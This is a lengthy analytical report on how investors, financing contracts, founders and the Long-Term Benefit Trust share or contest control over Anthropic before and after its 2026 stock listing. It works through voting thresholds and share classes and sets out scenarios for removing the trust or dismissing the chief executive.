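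Google has a similar limit of 14.99%, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The same analysis found that the prospectus's sections on major shareholders and related parties leave out Amazon and Google because those sections cover only holders of voting stock, although both companies appear elsewhere in the document. Before the listing, outsiders had even less information. *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake* (Siegler) reports that Google's exact stake became public through court documents that Anthropic's lawyers had sent to The New York Times without redactions.

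Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. Lichtenberg puts these sales at about 44% of revenue for January to September 2026, up from 11% three years earlier. A cloud company could therefore hurt Anthropic without breaking any contract by promoting a rival model more heavily. Google would have a reason to do so because its Gemini models compete with Claude for many of the same business customers.

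Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that they may put their own computing needs first. They can also see some of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she led the US Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create the deep conflicts that regulators had worried about.

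It is harder to say whether these investors would push for more caution or less. As a shareholder, Google would lose from a delay to a new Claude model, but as a competitor it might gain. Amazon may have pressed for caution at least once. *Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*, a June 2026 article in The Information, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was worried about one of Anthropic's models. A supplier with no votes can evidently still raise concerns, though the timing does not prove that Jassy caused the government's action.

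### What the financing contracts require

Broadcom, which designs chips with Google, has an even more complicated relationship with Anthropic. It supplies hardware, leases it to Anthropic, finances the lease, and bought $1 billion of Anthropic stock at the listing. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of Google's TPU chips, and Broadcom has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion, about a third of that sum, as KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reported from the filing.

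Rijo explains that this loan lets Anthropic issue Broadcom a note, instead of paying cash, when a quarterly payment for the equipment falls due. The note carries 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so $10 billion of notes would grow over five years to about $15.6 billion at the lower rate and about $19 billion at the higher one. The notes can also convert into shares, so Broadcom could end up owning more of the company.

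Anthropic has deposited cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. It warned investors that certain payment or performance defaults could make much of the lease due immediately and also limit its use of the $42 billion loan to pay for it.

A $63 billion transaction announced the same day as the public S-1 created a new company to buy Broadcom hardware and lease it to Anthropic. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark* (2026), three banks are arranging the loans that have first claim on the assets. Blackstone is providing the committed part of the loans that rank behind them. Blackstone and Morgan Stanley's investment arm also invested in Anthropic's Series G. Unlike shareholders, lenders get nothing beyond their interest and principal if a risky strategy succeeds spectacularly, so they mainly want Anthropic's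 revenue to be steady.

Under their financing agreements with Anthropic, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends on milestones for computing capacity, according to Rijo. Anthropic blacked out the targets, the price of the chips and several conversion prices in the filing, so readers can't tell how close it is to missing a revenue target. American securities rules allow a company to withhold terms that it treats as confidential and not material to investors.

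These contracts are part of the $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, that Anthropic reported in the November 10 version of its registration statement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic owes Google at least about $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion regardless of how much capacity it uses.

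### How a contract raises the price of a delay

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a revenue target. Suppose an investor has promised Anthropic $10 billion if its revenue reaches $20 billion in a given quarter. The company expects $21 billion, including $2 billion from a new model. Its testers then ask for three more months to investigate a worrying result.

1. Waiting lowers expected revenue for the quarter to $19 billion.
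2. Anthropic misses the target by $1 billion and cannot draw the $10 billion.
3. It has to borrow, sell shares or cut spending to fill the gap, perhaps on worse terms because its growth has slowed.
4. Directors who would have weighed the danger against $2 billion of lost sales must now also weigh it against a $10 billion hole in their plans.

Anthropic would have given the investor shares or taken on debt in return for the $10 billion, so going without it is not a loss in the way the missing sales are. But if the company had planned to buy chips with the money, it has to raise that amount elsewhere. This shortfall can arise even if the investor doesn't oppose the delay or know about it.

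A revenue target of this kind distorts decisions most when the company is close to it, because a few weeks of sales can then determine whether the money arrives. If Anthropic expected $30 billion of revenue, it could lose $2 billion of that and still collect the money, while if it expected $15 billion, it would miss the target whether it waited or not.

Fixed bills create a steadier pressure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a safety delay had cost Anthropic a tenth of that revenue, or $1.7 billion. Its costs would also have fallen if it could have returned the computers it no longer needed, but if it had to pay for them anyway, the loss could have roughly quadrupled, to about $2.3 billion.

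That calculation is slightly too pessimistic, because Anthropic would have paid lower fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and its researchers could have used some of the idle computers for the extra safety tests. However, third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the following 12 months. Anthropic must increase its revenue or spend its cash to meet those commitments, even before it pays its employees.

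Buying too little computing power is expensive too. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, which helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter into a loss. At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that a shortage sends customers to competitors, while too much capacity could leave the company without enough revenue to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If it does, it should be able to survive a delay of a few months. But he said this before Anthropic took on its current obligations to Broadcom, Google and Amazon in the spring of 2026.

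### The 2025 memo on Gulf money

A debate inside Anthropic about accepting money from Gulf states became public in July 2025, when Wired reported on a memo in which Amodei told employees the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. In 2024 Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money, citing national security.

Amodei's main reason was that he thought Gulf investors might have $100 billion or more to put into AI, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to keep building the most advanced models without some of that money. His rivals were already seeking it. He would have preferred that nobody took it, but he saw no contradiction in accepting it after others had.

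He distinguished between taking Gulf money and building large AI data centers in the region, which he still opposed. An authoritarian government that controlled such a data center might use it for military advantage or to pressure democracies. An investor with a small stake and no special rights would not have that kind of control.

Amodei admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators, and he disliked that. He also recognized that an investor who might join the next round has some soft power even without formal rights, because the company will hesitate to refuse its requests. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to extra conditions, and refusing if investors asked for them later.

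As Amodei had predicted in the memo, it drew an accusation of hypocrisy. Anthropic has long argued that democracies should lead in AI, and its *Public Benefit Report* now lists that lead among the company's goals. His reasoning also has no clear stopping point, because if a company may do whatever its competitors do to stay at the frontier, the least careful competitor sets the standard for everyone. The distinction between money and data centers sets a limit, but it depends on leaders continuing to say no after they come to rely on the money.

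MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates, co-led Anthropic's Series G, and the Qatar Investment Authority took part. Neither held a seat on the board as loops described it in October 2026. Anthropic needs any one Gulf investor less now that it can sell shares to the public, though both funds may still matter as customers or partners.

### Whether having many backers weakens each one

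Defenders of Anthropic can reply that no single investor has much power over it. It has dozens of shareholders, and its largest partners have no votes. It also uses chips made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and said in February that it could match each task to the chip best suited to it. If one supplier made an improper demand, the company could shift some work to another.

Anthropic could not quickly move all of its computing to other suppliers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, all of which own Anthropic stock, account for at least $404 billion of the company's commitments, or about 45% of the total. Google's cloud and Broadcom's lease depend on the same family of chips, so they are not fully independent sources of supply. Non-voting stock does not protect Anthropic here, because it does not limit the rent a shareholder can charge.

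The cash reserves are a better answer. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand according to its October filing, and Mowshowitz notes that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. With the money from the listing, it could pay more than two years of its commitments even if it earned nothing, assuming it had no other costs. That is easily enough for a three-month delay to one model. It might not be enough for a pause of several years or a permanent decision to stop building larger models, since the company would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computers it had bought to train and run them.

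Some suppliers also depend heavily on Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments equals 39% of revenue at Broadcom and at Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, and 63% at SpaceX. Those companies would probably rather renegotiate than push such a customer into default. The largest clouds depend on Anthropic much less, with figures of about 4% for Google's parent company, 2% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. They could afford to lose its business, though Amazon and Google would also damage their stakes in Anthropic, which are worth far more to them than a year of its payments.

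Having many backers therefore protects Anthropic much better against a demand that only one of them makes, such as a Gulf fund's request for a data center, than against something they all want. Shareholders, lenders and chip suppliers nearly all want Anthropic's revenue to grow, and the board can feel pressure not to disappoint them even if none of them threatens the company or contacts the others.

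The directors have the most control over this pressure before they sign a contract. They can refuse a revenue target, buy less capacity, or ask for a clause that extends a deadline if the company holds back a model for safety reasons. A signed contract still binds the company when new directors join, even if the trustees chose them because they are more cautious. Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs until 2036, and some of its commitments last until 2045.

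## Whether shareholders could remove the trust after the February 2026 round

Investors also had a formal power over the trust, called the shareholder override. But in the nine months between the Series G and the listing, outside investors probably could not have used it without some of the founders. This conclusion is based on rules that Anthropic had only partly published and on estimates of who held the votes.

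### The rules in February 2026

By February 2026, two of the original three ways to change the trust remained. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change, or a supermajority of stockholders could make one without the trustees. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust agreement, the company's charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company all used "a single, harmonized set of processes" for such changes.

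The trustees and directors had lost the power to make changes between themselves in November 2024, when the trust became able to elect a majority of the board. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's 2024 post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quoted the formula for this date, which was the earlier of May 24, 2027, and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the date came two and a half years before the 2027 deadline.

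The override became harder to use one year later, in November 2025, three months before the Series G. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the clause in full. Article IV(D)(4) of the certificate defined a "Transfer Approval Threshold", which stockholders could reach by passing either of two tests:

| Test | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All votes together | 75% | 85% |
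| Class by class (all three must approve): | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than half | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than half | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than half | 75% |

Neither test counted non-voting preferred stock or the trust's own Class T stock. The class-by-class test also excluded common stock held by employees who were not founders.

The March 2025 version of the certificate kept these thresholds. Anthropic would normally have had to amend the certificate again to create the Series G shares, so applying the thresholds to February 2026 assumes that any such amendment didn't change them.

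### Where the override sat

In October 2026, loops read the certificate Anthropic had amended that September and found nothing that would let other shareholders override the trust. Although this seems to contradict the thresholds Stein-Perlman found in an earlier version, both readings are most likely right, because the thresholds limited changes to the certificate without giving stockholders the power to end the trust by themselves.

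A Delaware company's board must first propose any change to its charter, and changes to the trust's provisions needed approval from 75% of Anthropic's directors, which means six on a board of seven. The trust elects four directors, so any two of them could have blocked such a change. Stein-Perlman places the 75% rule in Article IX in one passage and Article XI in another.

Article IV(D)(4)(b) allowed the Class T stock to convert into ordinary common stock, which would have ended the trust's special power to elect directors. But according to loops, the conversion required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. Stein-Perlman had read the clause the same way two years earlier. He also thought that Article IV(D)(5)(a) prevented Anthropic from taking away the trust's powers while the Class T stock existed. He had first suspected that the company could get around this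 by rewriting Article VIII(B), which sets out who elects each director, but he decided that Article IV(D)(5)(a) prevented that too.

Together, these clauses would have let the trust keep its powers forever unless it chose to give them up. Stein-Perlman wrote that this "seems crazy" and suspected he had misunderstood the document. Such an outcome also conflicts with the lawyers' statement that a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees.

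There is no conflict if the override was in the trust agreement, as loops inferred. If the procedures were harmonized, the trust agreement would have used the same two tests as the certificate. Stockholders who met either test could then have rewritten the agreement to replace the trustees, and the new trustees could have consented to converting the Class T stock. This sequence is inferred from the lawyers' description, and neither loops nor Stein-Perlman had seen the agreement when they wrote.

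Other outsiders could not check the trust's terms either. Bilanz reported on October 22 that the terms were still undisclosed while Anthropic's executives had been promoting its revenue growth and technology to prospective investors. The terms that Anthropic filed four days later may differ from those in force in February, because the company was changing its share structure for the listing.

The certificate also implied that the trust had joined another private contract, a "Voting Agreement". loops suggested that this agreement might bind the trust to elect directors in certain ways. If it did, shareholders could have influenced the trust's seats without using the override.

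### Suing the trustees

The right to enforce the trust is separate from the right to change it. Section 3556(c) of title 12 of the Delaware Code allows a purpose trust's agreement to name who may enforce the trust, and Anthropic's agreement named the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders.

If the trustees stopped filling board seats for two years, a qualifying group of stockholders could ask a court to order them to fill the seats. The group could not ask the court to abolish the trust over a safety delay that lowered the share price, because the trustees would have broken no rule. To abolish it, the group would need the votes for an override.

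The minimum holding period also makes the clause hard for a newcomer to exploit. Someone who bought shares to attack the trust would have to wait before suing, and so might Series G investors who had never owned Anthropic stock before. The lawyers did not say how long the wait is or how large the stake must be.

Investors might still have used a lawsuit to pressure the trustees. The trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission, and a commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* asked whether this obliges them to make sure the company is profitable. A court would probably not impose that obligation, because the trust's purpose requires balancing the two. But stockholders could argue that the trustees had ignored profit altogether, and the prospect of defending that case might make some trustees more cautious.

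### Who had the votes

The Series G investors bought about 7.9% of Anthropic, far too little to reach 85% of the votes. That stake was probably also too small to block an 85% vote, since blocking one takes just over 15%.

The founders probably could have blocked a shareholder vote to remove the trust. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites a report by The Information that Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company and that the six other co-founders each had a roughly equal share. Together, they would have owned about 14%, slightly below the blocking level, but some other shares carried no vote. If a quarter of all shares were non-voting, the founders would have held about 18.7% of the votes (14/75), which is above the blocking level.

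Amazon and Google together held 28% of the company after the listing, all in non-voting stock, and other business partners held more. The listing changed every shareholder's percentage, and Amazon converted some of its notes into shares then, so 28% is only a rough estimate of their combined stake in February.

The table shows how shareholders' ability to remove the trust depends on these assumptions. Under the all-votes test, any group with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked removal.

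| Holders | Share of company | Share of votes if 25% of shares are non-voting | Share of votes if 28% are non-voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series G investors | 7.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| Seven founders with 2% each | 14.0% | 18.7% | 19.4% |
| Seven founders with 1.5% each | 10.5% | 14.0% | 14.6% |
| Eight founders with 2% each | 16.0% | 21.3% | 22.2% |

"About 2%" could mean anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, and at the bottom of that range the founders would have needed a little support from other shareholders. The report came out after Series H had diluted existing holders, so the founders' stakes were probably slightly larger in February.

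The last row accounts for uncertainty about the number of founders. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the October filing left Mann out of the group that would control the founders' votes, although Anthropic said it was still fair to call him a co-founder. The private Voting Agreement defined who counted as a founder for the earlier thresholds, and it may have included him. The size of his stake is also an assumption.

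Dario Amodei may have controlled more votes than his own shares carried. Two irrevocable proxies that Rijo found among the exhibits give Amodei the votes of two charities that own Anthropic stock. If the proxies were in force before the listing, the founders' block was larger than the table shows.

The table may also understate the votes of both founders and investors, because private valuations usually include shares that nobody can vote yet. At the listing, the broad share count was about 18 billion and the narrow count about 13 billion. If that ratio also applied in February and a quarter of existing shares were non-voting, the Series G investors held about 14.6% of the votes. That is just short of a blocking share, but all 39 investors would have had to vote together, and Microsoft and Nvidia may well have received non-voting stock.

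Series H made it more plausible that investors could together block an attempt to remove the trust. Excluding the $15 billion from large cloud companies, buyers in the two rounds owned about 12.5% of Anthropic by the end of May. If a quarter of all shares were non-voting, those buyers had about 16.7% of the votes. Investors who trusted the trustees more than the founders could have used those votes to defend the trust.

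Blocking the all-votes test alone would not have protected the trust, because stockholders needed to pass only one of the two tests to remove it. Any two of seven founders with equal holdings could block the class-by-class test, since they held 28.6% of the founders' stock and the test required 75% of it to approve. Blocking the all-votes test would have taken six founders if each owned 2% of the shares and a quarter of all shares were non-voting. Six would have held 16.0% of the votes, and five only 13.3%.

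The Series A investors, who put in $124 million in 2021, could also defeat the class-by-class test if holders of more than half of their stock refused. They included Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on the dangers of AI, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Investors with those interests might have been reluctant to abolish the trust, though they could have sold some of their shares by 2026.

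### Whether an activist could have assembled the votes

An activist investor buys part of a company to change how it is run. An activist who thought the trust was costing Anthropic money could have tried to buy enough votes to remove it, hoping to profit when the share price rose.

If three quarters of the shares carried votes, buying 85% of the votes would have meant buying about 64% of the company. That stake was worth $242 billion at the February valuation and $615 billion at the May one, before any premium to persuade holders to sell. An activist also could not have bought the shares on an exchange, because Anthropic was private, and private companies commonly restrict who can buy their shares.

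Persuading existing investors to vote for removal would have been cheaper. But if the founders held 18.7% of the votes, an activist who won over every other holder would have had only 81.3%, and would still have needed two of the seven founders to reach 85%.

Supporters of the trust can reply that the founders and staff would have refused to remove it, which is plausible if outsiders had led the campaign. If employees with 3% of the company had opposed removal, they would have added 4% of the votes, and five founders could then have blocked it without the other two.

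New share sales could have diluted the founders' blocking stake, as Fried and Reiter expected, but not quickly. With a quarter of shares non-voting, the founders needed just over 11.25% of the company to block the all-votes test. To dilute their 14% stake to that level, new shares would have had to make up about a fifth of the enlarged company, and those sold in Series H made up less than 7%.

The founders' block also weakened the override as a protection for investors. If the trustees had become negligent, investors would have had to persuade at least some founders to help remove them. Fried and Reiter's description of the override as a "kill switch" for investors is therefore somewhat misleading for this period.

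### If the founders had agreed with investors

Shareholders could have removed the trust much more easily with the founders' support. Six of the seven founders, with equal holdings, plus half of the Series A stock and three quarters of the other voting preferred stock would have been enough to pass the class-by-class test. Employees could have protested or resigned, but their common stock did not count in the vote.

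A coalition of founders and investors might have needed less than half of all votes. In an example with partly invented numbers, founders owned 14% of the company, Series A investors 3%, other voting preferred holders 28%, and employees and others with voting common stock 30%. The remaining 25% carried no vote. Six founders would have supplied 12 percentage points, the Series A investors 1.5 and the other preferred holders 21, for a total of 34.5 of the 75 points that carried votes, or 46%. The 85% threshold therefore gave the trust strong protection against outsiders but not against an agreement between founders and investors.

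The trust-elected directors could still have refused to amend the certificate. Their refusal would have made little difference if the override worked through the trust agreement, because the replacement trustees could have removed those directors and elected others.

Founders and investors would have been most likely to agree to remove the trust if the trustees had used their power against management. If the trust-elected directors had dismissed Dario Amodei, or stopped a model that the founders thought Anthropic needed to keep up with its rivals, investors worried about their money and founders who disagreed with the decision could both have wanted to remove the trustees. The founders' loyalty protected the trust from an activist, but it would have been weakest in such a dispute. Since the listing, the founders may not need the investors' help, if Mowshowitz is right that the employees'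 votes are enough.

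## Who controls Anthropic since its stock market listing

The Long-Term Benefit Trust and Founder LLC, a company that seven co-founders own, have shared control of Anthropic since its stock market offering closed on November 20, 2026. The Trust elects most of the directors, and public shareholders have no vote on those seats. Founder LLC has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so public shareholders cannot win those votes if the founders jointly oppose them.

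The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its existing shareholders to approve the founders' collective control of most corporate matters. People who bought shares in November did not get to vote on it.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic described five classes of common stock on the cover of its registration statement. Only Class A trades on Nasdaq.

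| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share on general matters | Full |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes most directors; no general votes | None |
| F | Founder LLC, which has the only share | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including elections for the remaining directors | None |
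| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

A business partner can buy more Class N stock without gaining any influence over general votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google paid about $10 billion for shares at the listing and still has no ordinary vote. But Class N stock generally converts to Class A stock when sold to an unrelated buyer, so if Amazon sold its whole 14.6% stake to investment funds, the number of Class A votes would grow by about a fifth.

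Even that would not reduce the founders' voting power, because the Class F share carries a fixed percentage of the votes rather than a fixed number. If the Class A shares had 9.98 billion votes, the Class F share would have 10.02 billion, or 50.1% of the 20 billion total. If Anthropic then sold 998 million more Class A shares, the Class F share would automatically gain about 1.002 billion votes and remain at 50.1%.

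*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement with those at other founder-led companies and at the New York Times. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that have ten votes each. These shares are also worth money, and they generally lose their extra votes if he sells them. The Class F share has no economic value, so Anthropic's founders would not lose their majority just by selling ordinary stock. The trust's power is more like that of the family behind the New York Times, whose special class of stock elects most of the company's board.

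### Why the two powers cannot be added

Directors are in effect elected in two separate ballots. Only the trust votes for the Class T directors, who hold four of the seven seats. The founders' company and the Class A shareholders vote for the other three, and the founders' 50.1% lets their company win if its members agree. Popular AI points out that the trust and the founders' company can therefore elect the entire board between them.

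Neither the founders nor the trust can easily remove directors the other elected. Where a charter lets one class of stock elect certain directors, Delaware law lets only that class remove them without cause, meaning without proof of misconduct. Without such proof, the founders could not vote out Reed Hastings, whom the trust elected, and the trust could not vote out Daniela Amodei.

Selling the company through a merger would require approval from the board and then from shareholders. The trust-elected directors could block the sale at the board stage if they stayed united, and the founders could defeat it in the shareholder vote. The founders could also supply a bare majority in favor by themselves, even if every other shareholder thought the price too low.

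Neither body makes everyday decisions. According to Popular AI, Anthropic's registration statement expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. This casts doubt on Bilanz's report, shortly before the filing, that the trust can block company decisions directly.

### How the founders' company votes

Dario and Daniela Amodei share Founder LLC with Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. The seven decide by majority how to cast the votes of the Class F share, and must cast them all the same way. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) observed that any four of them can therefore settle a general shareholder vote. The Amodei siblings need to persuade two of the other five to form a majority.

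The controlling group could shrink over time. Popular AI describes the rule as a majority of the "continuing" founders, which suggests that founders who leave no longer count. If two of the seven left, three of the remaining five could control 50.1% of the votes.

When the continuing founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A shareholders vote 60% to 40% in favor, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. Ordinary shareholders therefore decide the outcome when the founders are deadlocked. A deadlock would become more likely if one founder left, because six people can split evenly without anyone abstaining.

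The founders' own Class A shares would still count in a deadlock. If each founder had about 2% of the company before the listing, together they probably owned about 13% after it. That would give them about 18% of the Class A votes, assuming that 28% of all shares are non-voting. Rijo found proxies among the exhibits that let Dario Amodei vote two charities' shares. These could also matter in a close contest, but they make little difference while most of the founders agree.

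Benjamin Mann, the co-founder whom the filing left out of Founder LLC, has no say in how the LLC votes. As an employee, he may instead receive Class E stock.

The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. KSL reports that it will disappear once most of the co-founders are gone, so their majority could last for decades if they stay. Once the share disappears, the board will become "staggered", with elections for about a third of its seats each year. Many companies once used staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually.

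### Who can change or end the trust

Anthropic filed the trust agreement as Exhibit 99.1 to its registration statement and the founder agreement as Exhibit 99.2. It is unclear whether the shareholder override in the current agreement still uses the 75% and 85% thresholds from before the listing. But Delaware law and the division of votes make some ways of removing the trust much harder than others.

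Amending the company's charter against the trust's wishes is probably the hardest option. Under section 242 of Delaware's corporation law, a class of stock must separately approve any amendment that would harm its special rights. In 2024 Delaware's supreme court confined this protection to rights that belong specifically to the class. The trust's right to elect directors is clearly one of them, and the trust holds the only Class T share, so it could veto the amendment. The board would also have to propose the amendment first, and the trust elects most of the board.

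The same law also lets employees block a charter amendment that would take away the special voting rights of Class E stock, even if the founders and the public shareholders all supported it.

Changing the trust agreement or replacing the trustees is a more plausible route. Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. If the Class F votes count, public shareholders cannot meet a supermajority requirement alone, because all the Class A shares have only 49.9% of the total. The founders could not either, because their Class A shares would raise their 50.1% to only roughly 59%.

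If the old 85% test still applied to all votes, the founders would need another 26 percentage points, or nearly two thirds of the 41% of votes that other shareholders hold. A 75% test would require 16 more points, or about two fifths of those shareholders' votes. These figures would not apply if the agreement excludes the Class F share or requires each class to approve separately.

Other accounts give some support to Mowshowitz's claim that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give employees special stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. After the filing, Popular AI described Class E stock as carrying votes on specified protections. Changes to the trust are an obvious subject for such votes, since the founders and trustees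 could easily disagree about them.

The claim is therefore credible, but only in a narrow sense of "overrule". Founders and employees cannot outvote the trust when it elects its directors to Anthropic's board, because only Class T stock carries a vote in those elections. They would have to change the trust's powers or replace the trustees with new ones, who could then choose different directors. Either step would be much more drastic than reversing one decision and would probably attract much public attention.

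The employees would also have to agree to any proposal to abolish the trust. If their votes break ties, they could side with either the trustees or the founders, and both would have to compete for their support.

Management can influence who these voters are because it decides whom to hire. Employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E stock, according to Rijo. This rule prevents a rival's employees from voting on Anthropic's governance. It also stops a researcher who resigns in protest and joins a competitor from voting to defend the trust, so many such resignations could leave an electorate more loyal to management.

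The trustees can still deal with an incompetent colleague by refusing to reappoint them for another one-year term, without involving the founders or employees. But this doesn't address the concerns of critics who distrust the trustees as a group.

### What "controlled company" status permits

Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" when one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for electing directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees for executive pay and board nominations. Its audit committee, which oversees the accounts, must still be independent.

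Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over its board. KSL reported that the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, on its nominating committee.

According to Ortutay, the founders will probably control this committee, whose consent the trust needs to fill or vacate the fourth of its board seats. Stokel-Walker writes that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Both accounts can be true if the trust has four seats but full control of only three. Anthropic wrote on the cover of its registration statement that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which allows for such an exception.

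Because the trust has power over the board, Anthropic has an exemption from ordinary Nasdaq rules that helps the founders limit the trust's power. Without the exemption, Daniela Amodei could not normally have served on the nominating committee.

The trust's directors have more influence outside board votes. Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both elected by the trust, are the members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director. The three can question management about the risks of a new model without relying on an executive to set the agenda, but they would need a fourth vote to win a decision on the full board.

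### If public shareholders demand faster growth

Suppose Anthropic delays a powerful model for six months, its share price falls by a fifth, and the largest investment funds demand that it release the model immediately. The funds could propose a shareholder resolution or nominate their own board candidates.

If at least four of the founders agreed, they would defeat either attempt with the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote. Wise reports that Anthropic warned buyers they could not change the outcome of a shareholder vote or a director election "regardless of how they vote." Even if every Class A shareholder except the founders supported the funds, their side would have only about 41% of the total vote. The funds could not vote on the trust's directors.

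If the founders deadlocked, the funds' resolution could pass, because the Class F votes would follow those of the Class A shareholders. But most shareholder resolutions are only advisory, so the directors could ignore the result. The funds might then also win the three seats that the trust does not fill, but the trust's four directors would still be a majority.

The funds' best remaining option would be to sell their shares. That could make it more expensive for Anthropic, which has enormous computing bills, to raise money by issuing new stock. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Shareholders could not vote to take that authority away from the directors, but the directors might become less willing to use it.

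### If the trustees want a new chief executive

Suppose the trustees conclude that Dario Amodei is hiding safety problems and should be dismissed, while all the other founders support him. Only the board can remove him, and if all seven directors vote, four must agree.

The trust's four directors can dismiss Amodei as chief executive if they all vote to do so. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to prevent this, because shareholders do not vote on who is chief executive. They also cannot vote those four directors out, since only the holder of the Class T share can remove them without cause. Amodei could remain a director, however, because the founders control his board seat.

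If one of the three directors the trustees fully control hesitates, the trustees can replace that director and try again. They cannot replace the fourth without the nominating committee's consent, which Daniela Amodei and any allies on the committee would presumably refuse. If the fourth hesitates, then, the founders would win by four votes to three.

A vacancy in the fourth seat could help the chief executive too. In early October, loops found that one of the trust's four seats was empty and the charter let the chief executive break tied votes. If three trust-elected directors had voted to dismiss Amodei and the other three had opposed them, he could have broken the tie in his own favor. A court might have objected to him casting the deciding vote on his own job. The trustees would have avoided the problem by filling the seat beforehand. If the charter still has the same tie-breaking rule,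 they have a strong reason never to leave that seat vacant.

The dispute might continue even after Amodei's dismissal. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders could ask employees to help them replace the trustees, and the new trustees could then elect directors willing to rehire Amodei. Anthropic's employees might therefore be able to bring him back by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees forced their chief executive's return in 2023 by threatening to resign.

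The trustees' position would be strongest if they could show employees convincing evidence of wrongdoing. Without it, they might win the board vote but lose the trust soon afterwards. That risk could make them wait for evidence so clear that some founders would also support a change.

### After most of the founders have left

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will have all the votes on general matters. They will be able to choose the three directors the trust does not elect, block a merger and pass resolutions without the founders' support. The trust will keep its majority through Class T stock, which does not depend on the founders.

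The staggered board will delay shareholders who want to replace directors. Seven directors might divide into groups of two, two and three. If each group contained one of the three seats open to Class A shareholders, an activist would need three annual elections to win them all. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, so the activist could not get the seats sooner simply by calling a vote to remove the directors. Even if the activist won all three seats, the directors elected by the trust would have the majority.

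The staggered board would matter much more if the trust had also lost its power. Ordinary shareholders would then elect all seven directors, and an activist could win a majority in two annual elections. The directors would have at least a year to negotiate or look for another buyer. As KSL reports, Anthropic's public benefit provisions would still bind them.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once its founders leave. The trust would have less competition on the board, especially if independent directors took over the nominating committee. But the founders' departure would also remove the votes that now stop outside investors from acting alone. If the override still counted general shareholder votes, a large enough group of investors might end the trust. Amazon and Google could add to outside investors' votes by selling Class N shares to funds, which would gain a vote with each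 share.

The trust might therefore have its greatest influence over the board just as it becomes more exposed to investors. Employees' Class E votes could partly replace the protection the founders gave, if the agreement still required their consent. But by then, the employees may never have worked with the people who created the trust.

### Whether founder control protects the mission

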